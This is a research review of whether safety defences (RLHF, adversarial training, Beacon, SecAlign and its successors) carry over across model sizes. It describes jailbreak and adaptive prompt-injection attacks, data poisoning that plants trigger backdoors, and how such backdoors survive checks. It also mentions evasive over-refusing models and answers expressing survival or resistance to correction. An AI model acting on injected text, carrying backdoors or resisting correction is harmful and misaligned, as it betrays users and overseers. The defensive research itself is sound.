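The most direct way to test whether a defence transfers across model sizes is to train models of several sizes with it and attack them all in the same way. Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of size because developers train each model differently. Nearly all the controlled experiments use models well below 70B because strong attacks on large models cost so much.

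### Red teaming at three sizes in 2022

Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind with human attackers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B. The workers did not know which model they were talking to. At each size there were four versions:

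- a plain language model
- the same model with a prompt that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a version that wrote 16 answers and kept the two that a preference model rated least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the preference model as the scorer

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The other three versions showed no trend with size. The version that filtered its own answers was the hardest to attack at every size, but often because it was evasive. Human attackers found the prompted models about as easy to attack as the plain ones, although earlier static tests had suggested that the prompt alone protected models effectively.

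This is still some of the best evidence that safety training can work better on larger models. But the 52B model learned from a 52B preference model and the 2.7B model from a 2.7B one, so the larger model may have done better partly because its preference model was better. The results also depend heavily on the skills of a small group, because about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts.

### Size without safety training

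Howe and colleagues replaced the human attackers with automated attacks, which let them cover a much wider range of model sizes. They used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. Most tests were classification tasks with two possible answers, because even a tiny model can learn to sort emails but cannot hold a useful conversation. Two possible answers also make success easy to define, since an attack succeeds if it changes a correct answer into a wrong one.

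The six classification tasks were recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and comparing the lengths of two words. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. A seventh test, StrongREJECT, measured whether Qwen2.5's chat models refused harmful questions.

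Without safety training, the benefit of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the main attack, GCG, succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

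The refusal test gave a cleaner result, with robustness rising at every step from 0.5B to 14B. Howe and colleagues think this is because Alibaba had already given the chat models safety training, and larger models learn more from such training. However, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 7B and found that size gave strong protection against an attack that needs a lot of computation, but larger models were nearly as vulnerable as smaller ones to an attack that needs little. A study that uses only computation-heavy attacks could therefore overstate how much size helps.

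Attack success was much easier to predict from the attacker's computing budget than from model size. If p is the attack success rate and C is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

p / (1 − p) = k × Cᵃ,

where k and a are constants for a given model, task and attack. Suppose a is 1 and the attack succeeds 2% of the time. Ten times the computation would raise the rate to about 17%. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how much computation the attack used.

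### Adversarial training from 7.6M to 12B

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the attacked examples to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. Howe and colleagues started with classifiers that already did their tasks well. Each round had three steps:

1. They attacked 200 training examples using the current version of the model and added the results to a pool.
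2. They put together 1,000 examples for training. Up to 800 came from the pool, with a preference for recent and successful attacks, and the rest were ordinary examples.
3. They trained the model on this set and saved a checkpoint.

The attacks in step 1 got stronger from round to round because the model became too robust for the early ones to succeed. The team ran 60 rounds on the smallest Pythia model, eight on the 1B model and five on the largest, so as to use similar amounts of computation at every size. For the final tests, the team attacked 500 new examples, usually with a longer search than any used in training.

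Five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and more rounds brought it below 5% at all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. However, each classifier performed only one task, so the test could not show whether the same training would damage a general assistant.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each example takes more computation to process in a larger model, so total computation still rose with model size. All sizes improved at a similar rate, so large models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it.

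Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this trade-off by reanalysing the public data from these runs. The analysis used eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6B and measured the computation needed to bring the attack success rate on spam down to 10%. If N is the number of parameters, the fitted relation was

computation ∝ N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78.

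The number of training examples fell in proportion to 1/N^0.42, where N is model size, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it to a little over a third. Each example takes about ten times as much computation in a model ten times larger, so the total computation rises about fourfold. The exponents for the other three tasks in the reanalysis ranged from 0.35 to 0.49.

Larger models took more computation to defend, but the defence was a smaller share of pretraining computation, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. If the same exponent held from 8B to 70B, adversarial training would need about 3.7 times as much computation, or between 2.5 and 5.4 times across the interval.

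The true figure may well be higher. The smaller models trained for more rounds, and against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their costs and made costs appear to grow more slowly with size. The four smallest models all trained for the same number of rounds, but their range of sizes is too narrow to give a useful estimate.

The exponent may also rise with size. Suppose one part of a defence costs 90 units and grows as N^0.4, and another costs 10 units and grows as N^1.2. At ten times the size, the total rises from 100 to 385, which looks like an exponent of 0.59. Extrapolating to a hundred times the size gives about 1,480, but the actual total is about 3,080, because the faster-growing part now makes up most of the cost. Canale proves that whenever a cost is a sum of such power laws, a fit to small models underestimates the cost at larger sizes. The spam data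 show some sign of this upward curve, but not enough to rule out chance.

### Who gains when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation spent on attack and defence. Their plot has the defender's adversarial training on the horizontal axis and the computation needed for a 2% attack success rate on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

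attack computation ∝ (defence computation)ˢ.

With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double its computation each time the defender does to keep the same success rate. All the measured slopes were below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more computation when the defender doubled its own. If both sides doubled their computation, the attack success rate would go up. In this sense, attackers had the advantage at every size tested.

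The case for defenders comes from comparing the lines for different model sizes. As models get larger, the lines move up and to the left, so the attacker needs more computation for a given amount used for defence. If that shift continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it, even if the slope for each model stayed below 1.

This is a weaker promise than it may seem. Part of the upward shift occurs because each step of an attack takes more computation on a larger model, even if that model is no more robust. An attacker who can develop attacks on a smaller model and reuse them avoids some of that computation. However, the plot counts the attacker's computation for a single input, whereas the defender trains the model once and protects every input. The point where the two amounts are equal therefore does not show which side is better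 able to continue.

### Protection against different attacks

Real attackers need not use the attack from training. Howe and colleagues therefore tested their models against several others, with these results:

| Change from training to testing | Result |
|---|---|
| Same attack, longer search | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| A different, weaker attack | Protection carried over at all sizes |
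| Attack text moved from the end to 90% of the way through the prompt | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Attack text moved to the start of the prompt | Protection did not carry over reliably at any size |
| Trained on random text, tested with the strong attack | Small models improved somewhat; large ones gained little |

The third row is the best evidence that size helps a defence generalise, although the benefit varied with the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model coped with the moved text on spam, but not on the harder harmlessness task. The benefit was also narrow, because moving the same kind of attack further defeated all the models, as the fourth row shows. Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed because it was so expensive.

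The last row is an exception to the usual pattern. After training on random text, the strong attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while large models, which had started out more robust, improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned a simple rule, to ignore odd text, and that the large models had little left to gain from it. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained this way reached the 10% target. The choice of training attack mattered more here than model size.

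None of these experiments tested a 70B model. The largest models to receive adversarial training were Pythia at 11.6B and Qwen2.5 at 7B, and the largest model tested without it was 14B. A 70B model is six times the size of that Pythia model and ten times the size of that Qwen2.5 model. It would also usually be a general assistant, not a classifier.

### Reinforcement learning for safety from 0.6B to 14B

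A more recent experiment trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, applied one method, Beacon, to five sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B. Beacon builds on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt against their group's average. The size of the update for answer i depends on its advantage:

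advantage = (reward of answer i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If all the answers in a group are equally unsafe, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the prompts it handles worst. If each answer has a probability q of being safe, the chance that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G.

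A group of eight answers has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe answers when the model answers safely half the time, a 34% chance when it does so 5% of the time, and an 8% chance when it does so 1% of the time. In a preliminary run with ordinary GRPO, about half the groups were entirely unsafe.

Beacon gives the model a safe reference answer to imitate on harmful prompts, so the model can still learn to answer safely when all its own answers are unsafe. It also concentrates on the groups' most informative answers. To limit unnecessary refusals, on harmless prompts it rewards usefulness as well as safety and keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

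At all five sizes, Beacon had the lowest safety error of the methods compared and the highest reasoning score. The safety error averages the harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks and the rate of refusing harmless questions on a fourth. It fell by between 15.6 and 30.4 percentage points, depending on the size. The 4B and 8B models show how this compares with ordinary GRPO:

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
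|---|---|---|
| Safety error before training | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| After ordinary GRPO | 24.9% | 15.5% |
| After Beacon | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning score before training | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Reasoning score after Beacon | 78.0% | 80.6% |

Ordinary GRPO made the 4B model slightly worse and the 8B model somewhat better, so a team that tested only one size could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Beacon's results were much more consistent. Keeping 75% of its sampled answers worked best at all three sizes between 1.7B and 8B where the researchers varied that setting.

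The starting model still mattered a lot. On a 7B model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, Beacon left a safety error of 16.3%, more than eight times that of Qwen3 8B. Since two models of nearly the same size can differ this much, a difference between an 8B and a 70B model may not be due to scale alone.

Four automated attacks on Beacon also had an average success rate of only 1.3%. But the comparison across the five model sizes used fixed benchmark prompts, so it shows transfer from 0.6B to 14B only on static tests.

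Other recent work on defences stops at a similar model size. *Jailbreak to Protect*, a 2026 paper on keeping models safe while users fine-tune them, includes tests on models from 4B to 13B parameters. It reports no need for more safety data within that range, but leaves larger frontier models to future work.

### One training recipe up to 72B

Canale also ran new experiments that do reach the 70B range, using one training recipe on all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B. The training aimed to correct three behaviours: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view), choosing false answers to factual questions, and choosing answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival, or a resistance to correction.

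Canale trained every model using 4-bit QLoRA with rank 16, the same learning rate and batches of 32 examples. Regular tests during training showed how many examples each model needed to meet a fixed target without losing more than two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Because computation per example grows in proportion to model size, the exponent for computation is one higher than the exponent for examples.

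| Correction | Exponent for computation | Computation at ten times the size | Examples at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9× | 0.09× |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 | 3× | 0.3× |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 8× | 0.8× |

By these estimates, larger models could be corrected with fewer examples, but the reduction ranged from very large to almost none. For sycophancy, the data were too uncertain to show whether the cost grows more slowly than model size. Safety training therefore has no single scaling law, and a result for truthfulness does not carry over to sycophancy.

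The result for false answers depends partly on how Canale set the target. Every model had to reduce its error rate to 10%, and larger models can start closer to that level. Their advantage was much smaller when the target was set relative to each model's starting error. For both false answers and risky preferences, the exponent between neighbouring sizes rose towards 1 among the largest models, so the averages in the table probably understate the cost of going beyond 72B.

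Canale could include the 72B model because the test took little compute. Each question had two possible answers, the software only had to read the probability of each answer letter, and nobody attacked the corrected models. Even so, the registered experiment used just one random seed at 72B, compared with three at the other sizes. The study shows that a fixed recipe can change a 72B model's answers with a modest amount of data, but not that a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection would work at that size.

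### Poisoned training data

The ability to learn from fewer examples can also make a model less safe. In data poisoning, someone adds harmful examples to a model's training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, of which a few bad documents make up a smaller share. The study pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, usually on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger.

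About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. If success depended on this percentage, the 13B model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, which made little difference.

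For a defender, the number of poisoned documents left after filtering matters more than their share of the data. A filter that leaves one bad document in a million may be adequate for a small dataset but not for a very large one. If the result extended to a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be enough to poison it, though they would make up 0.00003% of its data. This extrapolates to more than five times the largest model size tested, and the behaviour tested was simple. More complicated behaviours may need more examples.

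The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable to poisoning. The same 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3B model as in a 770M one. But the study covered only three sizes, up to 11B, and in another of its experiments the 11B model was the least affected.

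Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, followed this up with 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5B to 72B. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. One dataset taught the models to answer harmful requests, another taught political bias, and a third taught them to write insecure code when a prompt gave a certain year. After each of five passes through the data, the team scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning.

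Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. For harmful requests, the score rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. With natural logarithms, a 70B model would score about 0.14 higher than an 8B model. The trend for political bias was smaller but also statistically significant. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

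One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, could be the cause. The 2B version could also have been unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to be more affected was significant for all three datasets by the end of training.

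The two main studies have compatible findings. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data and found that larger ones learned more from the harmful part. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same, possibly because faster learning roughly cancels out the dilution. Bowen and colleagues used released models that already had different safety training, so they could not tell whether larger models learn everything faster or whether their refusals are easier to remove.

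In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the effect of poisoned text changed as training went on, as well as with model size. A fair comparison between two sizes therefore requires models at the same stage of training. Souly and colleagues compared models that had completed the same fraction of their training.

### Removing a backdoor

Poisoning matters less if later safety training removes the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test realistic post-training. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety fine-tuning was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. Together with their own results, this raises the possibility that backdoors become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow.

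Results from newer experiments are more mixed. Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 14B and then trained them on safe answers. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. When the defender did not know the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 8B. Differences in the backdoor and the training method could explain the conflict, and neither experiment tested a model as large as 70B.

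*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoned models of several sizes after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. After each stage, the models never produced the harmful output on ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger, and their abilities matched those of clean models. Checks of normal behaviour and benchmark scores are therefore unlikely to reveal whether a model has a backdoor, and a developer who relies on them could release a backdoored model of any of these sizes without noticing.

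## A prompt-injection defence carried from 8B to 70B

None of the controlled experiments attacked a defended 70B model. SecAlign partly fills that gap, because one team trained it at both 8B and 70B and ran the same adaptive test on both. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues first applied the method to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *SecAlign* (2024). When the team moved to 70B, the defended model could barely work as an agent. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues found the cause, fixed the method and renamed it Meta-SecAlign.

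### How SecAlign builds its training pairs

SecAlign starts from a public dataset of ordinary instructions with answers, and combines two entries to make each training example. Suppose one entry asks for a recipe and gives "omelette" as its data, and another asks about the origins of yoga. The software adds the yoga question after "omelette" in the data, which is marked as separate from the trusted request for a recipe. The good answer is then an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is an account of yoga. Both answers are already in the dataset, so the software only has to join pieces of text, and nobody has to label anything or write a harmful example.

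The team then trains the model on these pairs with DPO, which minimises −log σ(β(g − b)). Here g is the log-probability of the recipe under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the frozen starting copy, and b is the same difference for the yoga answer. Both models read the input with the stray question in it.

SecAlign sets β to 0.1. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the recipe by 2 and lowered that of the yoga answer by 8. Then g − b is 10, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. If the yoga answer drops by 30 instead, g − b is 32 and the loss is 0.04, so this pair has little further effect on the weights.

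StruQ, an earlier defence, trained the model only on good answers. A language model can write so many different texts that making a good answer more likely does little to make a bad one less likely. On Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the bad answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest attacks in the 2024 tests succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

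SecAlign did not reduce the 8B model's utility in those tests. Chen and colleagues measured utility with AlpacaEval2, which has no agent tasks. In this benchmark, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 general instructions with a reference model's answers.

### What happened at 70B

On Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign still stopped most fixed attacks, but it cut utility on AgentDojo from 59.8% (58 of 97 tasks completed) to 6.2% (6 tasks). The table compares SecAlign with the repaired method. SEP is a set of 9,160 ordinary instructions, each with its own injected instruction, and InjecAgent simulates about 1,000 tool calls.

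| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility** | | | |
| AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| SEP | 62.1% | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| AlpacaEval2 | 44.2% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 67.7% | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| **Attack success, fixed attacks** | | | |
| AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
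| InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

SecAlign had a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, compared with 1.9% for Meta-SecAlign, but it completed only 6% of its tasks. An agent that rarely does anything for the user will also rarely carry out an attacker's instructions, so a team that checked only attack success would have preferred SecAlign. Testing general knowledge alone would also have missed the problem, since that score fell by only about two points.

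### The shortcut and the two repairs

SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. The model could therefore lower its loss by ignoring whatever instruction came last, without learning which section to trust. That rule is harmless when the input has a single trusted instruction at the start. In AgentDojo, however, a system message with general instructions comes first and the user's request comes last. On a task that asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, a 70B model trained only with end-of-data injections returned an empty answer.

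The first fix varies the position of the stray instruction. In Meta-SecAlign, it comes at the start of the data in 45% of the training examples and at the end in another 45%. The other 10% use a different kind of injection that only makes sense at the end.

The second repair replaces the answers in the public dataset. An old OpenAI model wrote them, and they are often worse than what a current 70B model would write. Training on them pulls the model towards the older model's style as well as towards security. Meta-SecAlign has the undefended model write its own training answers instead. The model writes the good answer from the clean input and the bad answer from the stray question alone, so it does not have to be secure to write them.

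Chen and colleagues also trained 70B versions with only one of the repairs, and one with answers from GPT-5:

| Injection position | Source of answers | AgentDojo utility | WASP utility | MMLU-Pro | SEP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | Old dataset (SecAlign) | 6.2% | 45.9% | 65.4% | 12.4% |
| Start or end | Old dataset | 15.5% | 48.6% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
| End | The model itself | 15.5% | 48.6% | 59.9% | 4.0% |
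| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 59.5% | 67.3% | 36.2% |
| Start or end | The model itself (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5% | 59.5% | 67.6% | 4.0% |

Either repair alone raised AgentDojo utility to only 15.5%, but the two together raised it to 84.5%. A team that tried them one at a time could easily have abandoned both. Training on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model than Llama 3.3 70B, still left a SEP attack success rate of 36.2%, probably because much of the training went into imitating GPT-5's style.

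Meta-SecAlign also scores 25 points higher than the undefended model on AgentDojo. In the logs, the undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop, while the defended model mostly did not. The cause is unknown, and the gain did not appear in any other model the team tested. The undefended model's score of 59.8% is a poor baseline because that model was performing well below its ability.

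These AgentDojo runs also include a simpler defence, in which the software repeats the user's request after the outside data. Without this reminder, Meta-SecAlign scored 79.4% for utility and 2.3% for attack success, compared with 62.9% and 23.0% for the undefended model.

Placing injected instructions at random positions in training could have taught the model a new shortcut of ignoring instructions at either end of the data. To check, the team scattered 2 to 10 versions of one injected instruction through the middle of each of 11,000 news articles. Attacks succeeded on 52.9% of the articles with the undefended model and on none with Meta-SecAlign. Another test gave the models a trusted request to rewrite a sentence that was itself a command. The undefended model did this correctly 19.8% of the time and Meta-SecAlign 78.9%, so the training had not taught it to disregard commands in data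 altogether.

### Whether size explains the weaker protection at 70B

The adaptive test used 208 prompts at each size:

| Success of the adaptive attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.0% | 98.1% |
| SecAlign | 28.8% | 53.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 20.7% | 47.1% |

The attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign on 43 prompts at 8B and 98 at 70B, a difference far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Meta-SecAlign prevented about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded at 8B, and about half at 70B. The protection therefore did not fully transfer by the definition used here. SecAlign shows the same pattern, so the repairs did not cause it.

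The two columns differed in several ways besides model size, starting with the models' post-training. Chen and colleagues compared undefended versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which they ranked in that order from worst to best at following instructions. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also follows injected ones better. The two 70B models are the same size, so the difference between them must come from training. Running the adaptive test on Llama 3.1 70B would have removed this difference from the comparison of defended models.

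The training settings also differed. The 70B model had twice the learning rate (3.2 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.6 × 10⁻⁴) and half the LoRA rank (32 against 64), with α at 8 for both. LoRA scales the product of its added matrices by α/r, which is 0.25 at 70B and 0.125 at 8B, so the same values in those matrices change the weights twice as much at 70B. But the added matrices are smaller relative to the 70B model. For a square matrix as wide as the model, both settings train about 524,000 parameters, equal to 3.1% of the matrix's size at 8B and 0.8% at 70B. It is hard to say whether these differences raise or lower the result, and there was only one defended model per method at each size.

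The attacker also used more computation at 70B, because the limits on steps and candidates were the same for both models and each candidate takes about nine times as much arithmetic on the larger one. Howe and colleagues found that attack success depends strongly on the attacker's computation. With equal computation, the gap between 20.7% and 47.1% would probably be smaller.

The loss of utility is even harder to attribute to size, because the 8B comparison has no AgentDojo result and the larger study introduced a larger model and harder tests at the same time. The shortcut comes from the position of the injections in the training data, so an 8B SecAlign model may also have ignored its users' requests without anyone noticing.

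SecAlign lowered SEP utility by 7.3 points at 8B and 10.5 at 70B, so a wider set of tests would have shown some damage at the smaller size. On AlpacaEval2, the loss was 0.5 points at 8B and 5.5 at 70B. The old training answers could explain part of that difference, since they fall further short of what a stronger model would write. At 70B, with random positions in both cases, replacing the old answers with the model's own raised the AlpacaEval2 score from 40.6% to 44.7%. Size may therefore matter indirectly, because a fixed dataset gets worse relative to the model as the model improves.

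Small models can now do enough agent work to test whether the collapse also happens at 4B. Undefended Qwen3-4B completes 43.3% of AgentDojo's tasks. The test would require training it with the original SecAlign, but the published results for that model cover only Meta-SecAlign.

### What the larger model cost

Training made three passes through 19,157 preference pairs. The 70B run took 56 GPU-hours, at least 14 times as many as the 8B run. The arithmetic per token grows only about ninefold, so the larger run was probably less efficient. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 70B run would cost about $140 and the 8B run at most $10.

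Finding the cause of a failure multiplies these figures, because it means training several versions of the model. The five versions in the table of repairs would take about 280 GPU-hours at 70B and 20 at 8B.

Without retraining, a developer can lower LoRA's α to get a model between the defended and undefended ones. As the team raised α towards its trained value in the 70B model, average attack success fell steadily and average utility hardly changed. However, that average weights each benchmark by its number of test cases, so AgentDojo's 97 tasks count for about 0.2% of it. A developer adjusting α for an agent should check the agent scores separately.

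### Results from 4B to 109B

The team also applied Meta-SecAlign to three other models. Llama 4 Scout is an MoE model with 109B total and 17B active parameters. Each cell gives the result before and after training:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Llama 4 Scout, 109B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility | 43.3% → 42.3% | 89.7% → 87.6% | 56.7% → 54.6% |
| SEP utility | 75.4% → 73.0% | 83.2% → 82.3% | 58.4% → 58.5% |
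| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 37.9% → 37.9% | 81.3% → 79.3% | 57.1% → 54.0% |
| SEP attack success | 97.3% → 5.8% | 98.9% → 6.4% | 96.2% → 5.4% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 3.4% → 0.7% | 26.7% → 2.2% | 4.9% → 1.2% |
| InjecAgent attack success | 3.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 2.3% | 1.0% → 0% |

The repairs therefore work in two model families and in both dense and MoE designs. AgentDojo utility fell by one or two tasks in each model. Scout lost about three points on GPQA Diamond, but that benchmark has only 198 questions, so the loss could be due to chance.

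Including the 70B model's 4.0%, the defended models' SEP attack success rates all lie between 4% and 6.4%, with no trend by size. These rates all come from fixed attacks. The 70B model looked at least as safe as the others against such attacks, yet the adaptive attack still beat it on almost half the prompts. Scout's figures show that the method can protect a model of more than 100B parameters against known attacks, but how it would do against an attacker who adapts is unknown because no adaptive result has been published for it.

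### Newer adaptive attacks

Later attacks changed the comparison between sizes again. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tested Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.6-27B with three newer methods, two based on automatic search and one that trains a separate attacking model. They compared it with a new defence, also called SecPO:

| Attack success | Meta-SecAlign, 8B | SecPO, 8B | Meta-SecAlign, 27B | SecPO, 27B |
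|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search method | 89.1% | 12.3% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Second search method | 84.6% | 12.2% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained attacker | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

Against these attacks, Meta-SecAlign performs about equally badly at both sizes. The older test showed a difference between 8B and 70B partly because its attacks were weak enough to leave room for one. On 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, an attacker with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 78.8% of them against the 27B Meta-SecAlign model and 81.3% against the undefended one. The success rate measured with the fixed attack had been 2.2%.

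SecPO changes two parts of the method. The first is the input to the frozen copy in the DPO loss. In Meta-SecAlign, this copy receives the input with the injection, and because it has no defence, it is quite likely to give the bad answer. DPO therefore measures progress from an insecure starting point. In SecPO, the copy receives the clean input instead.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the yoga answer a log-probability of −20 with the stray question in its input and −120 without it. Training has lowered the answer to −60, and the recipe's log-probability is the same throughout. DPO measures the change from −20, so the answer has fallen by 40, the loss is about 0.02, and further training barely lowers it. SecPO measures from −120, which leaves the answer 60 too high. The loss is about 6, and training keeps pushing the answer down. In a comparison on the 8B model, DPO lowered the average log-probability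 of bad answers to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

The second change is adversarial training. For each training example, an automated search made 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on the current version of the 8B model. This took 18 hours on 16 H200s, or 288 GPU-hours, compared with at most 4 GPU-hours for Meta-SecAlign at the same size. Chen and colleagues then reused the injections to train the 27B model, which took 56 GPU-hours and required no further search.

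This suggests that a defence can be scaled with less compute by limiting the search to a small model and using ordinary training on the large one. Whether this worked depended on the loss. With the same injections and the old DPO loss, the first search method succeeded 29.2% of the time at 8B and 60.9% at 27B. With the SecPO loss, the rates were 12.3% and 13.3%. The trained attacker showed the opposite pattern with the DPO loss, succeeding more often against the 8B model (23.5%) than the 27B one (6.5%). The two models also come from different families, and nobody has yet published the same test at 70B.

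Another follow-up shows the risk of relying on one adaptive attack. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B with a score for each token it generated instead of one preference per answer. In their tests, a trained attacker succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD, with average utility unchanged. But the SecPO team's first search method succeeded against SecOPD 86.7% of the time.

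Even fixed-attack results are hard to compare between papers. The three teams, which share members, all applied Meta-SecAlign to Qwen3.6-27B, yet they report SEP attack success rates of 2.9%, 6.4% and 28.9%. Each team trained or scored its model somewhat differently. Such differences could easily also explain a gap between an 8B result in one paper and a 70B result in another.

### Injections that take effect later

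Meta-SecAlign's training examples each contain a single exchange. In September 2026, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues tested the 70B version on conversations with two exchanges (*Defusing Explosive Prompts*). In these conversations, the injected instruction arrives in outside data during the first exchange but takes effect only after the user's next message.

In 2,002 pairs of AgentDojo episodes, Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero. It cut the success rate of delayed injections from 27.5% to 11.8%, and the remaining successes all came in the second exchange. By then the injected text is part of the conversation's history, and the newest message comes from the user. Meta-SecAlign had learned to ignore instructions in newly arrived data, which does not cover injected text already in the history.

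The 70B model is the only defended size in this study, so it cannot show whether the weakness grows with scale. Its results for undefended models do show how much the comparison depends on the attack. Immediate injections succeeded 13.4% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1% against Llama 3.1 70B. Delayed ones succeeded 18.6% and 26.1% of the time. The larger model was much safer by one measure and less safe by the other. (Both ran at 4 bits, which may have affected the rates.)

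Szczepaniak and colleagues then continued Meta-SecAlign's training with DPO on 1,200 pairs that rewarded the model for leaving delayed instructions alone. The best checkpoint, after 50 steps, lowered the attack success rate to 9.6%, but by 150 steps it had risen to 10.4%. The gain may have been small because there were too few examples or because this kind of training suits the problem poorly, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

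A small, separate classifier that screens incoming documents did somewhat better on delayed injections. After retraining on examples of them, it reduced their success by 78%, compared with 65% for the further-trained model. The classifier still let 12.9% of immediate injections succeed, while Meta-SecAlign stopped all of those, so a developer has reason to use both.

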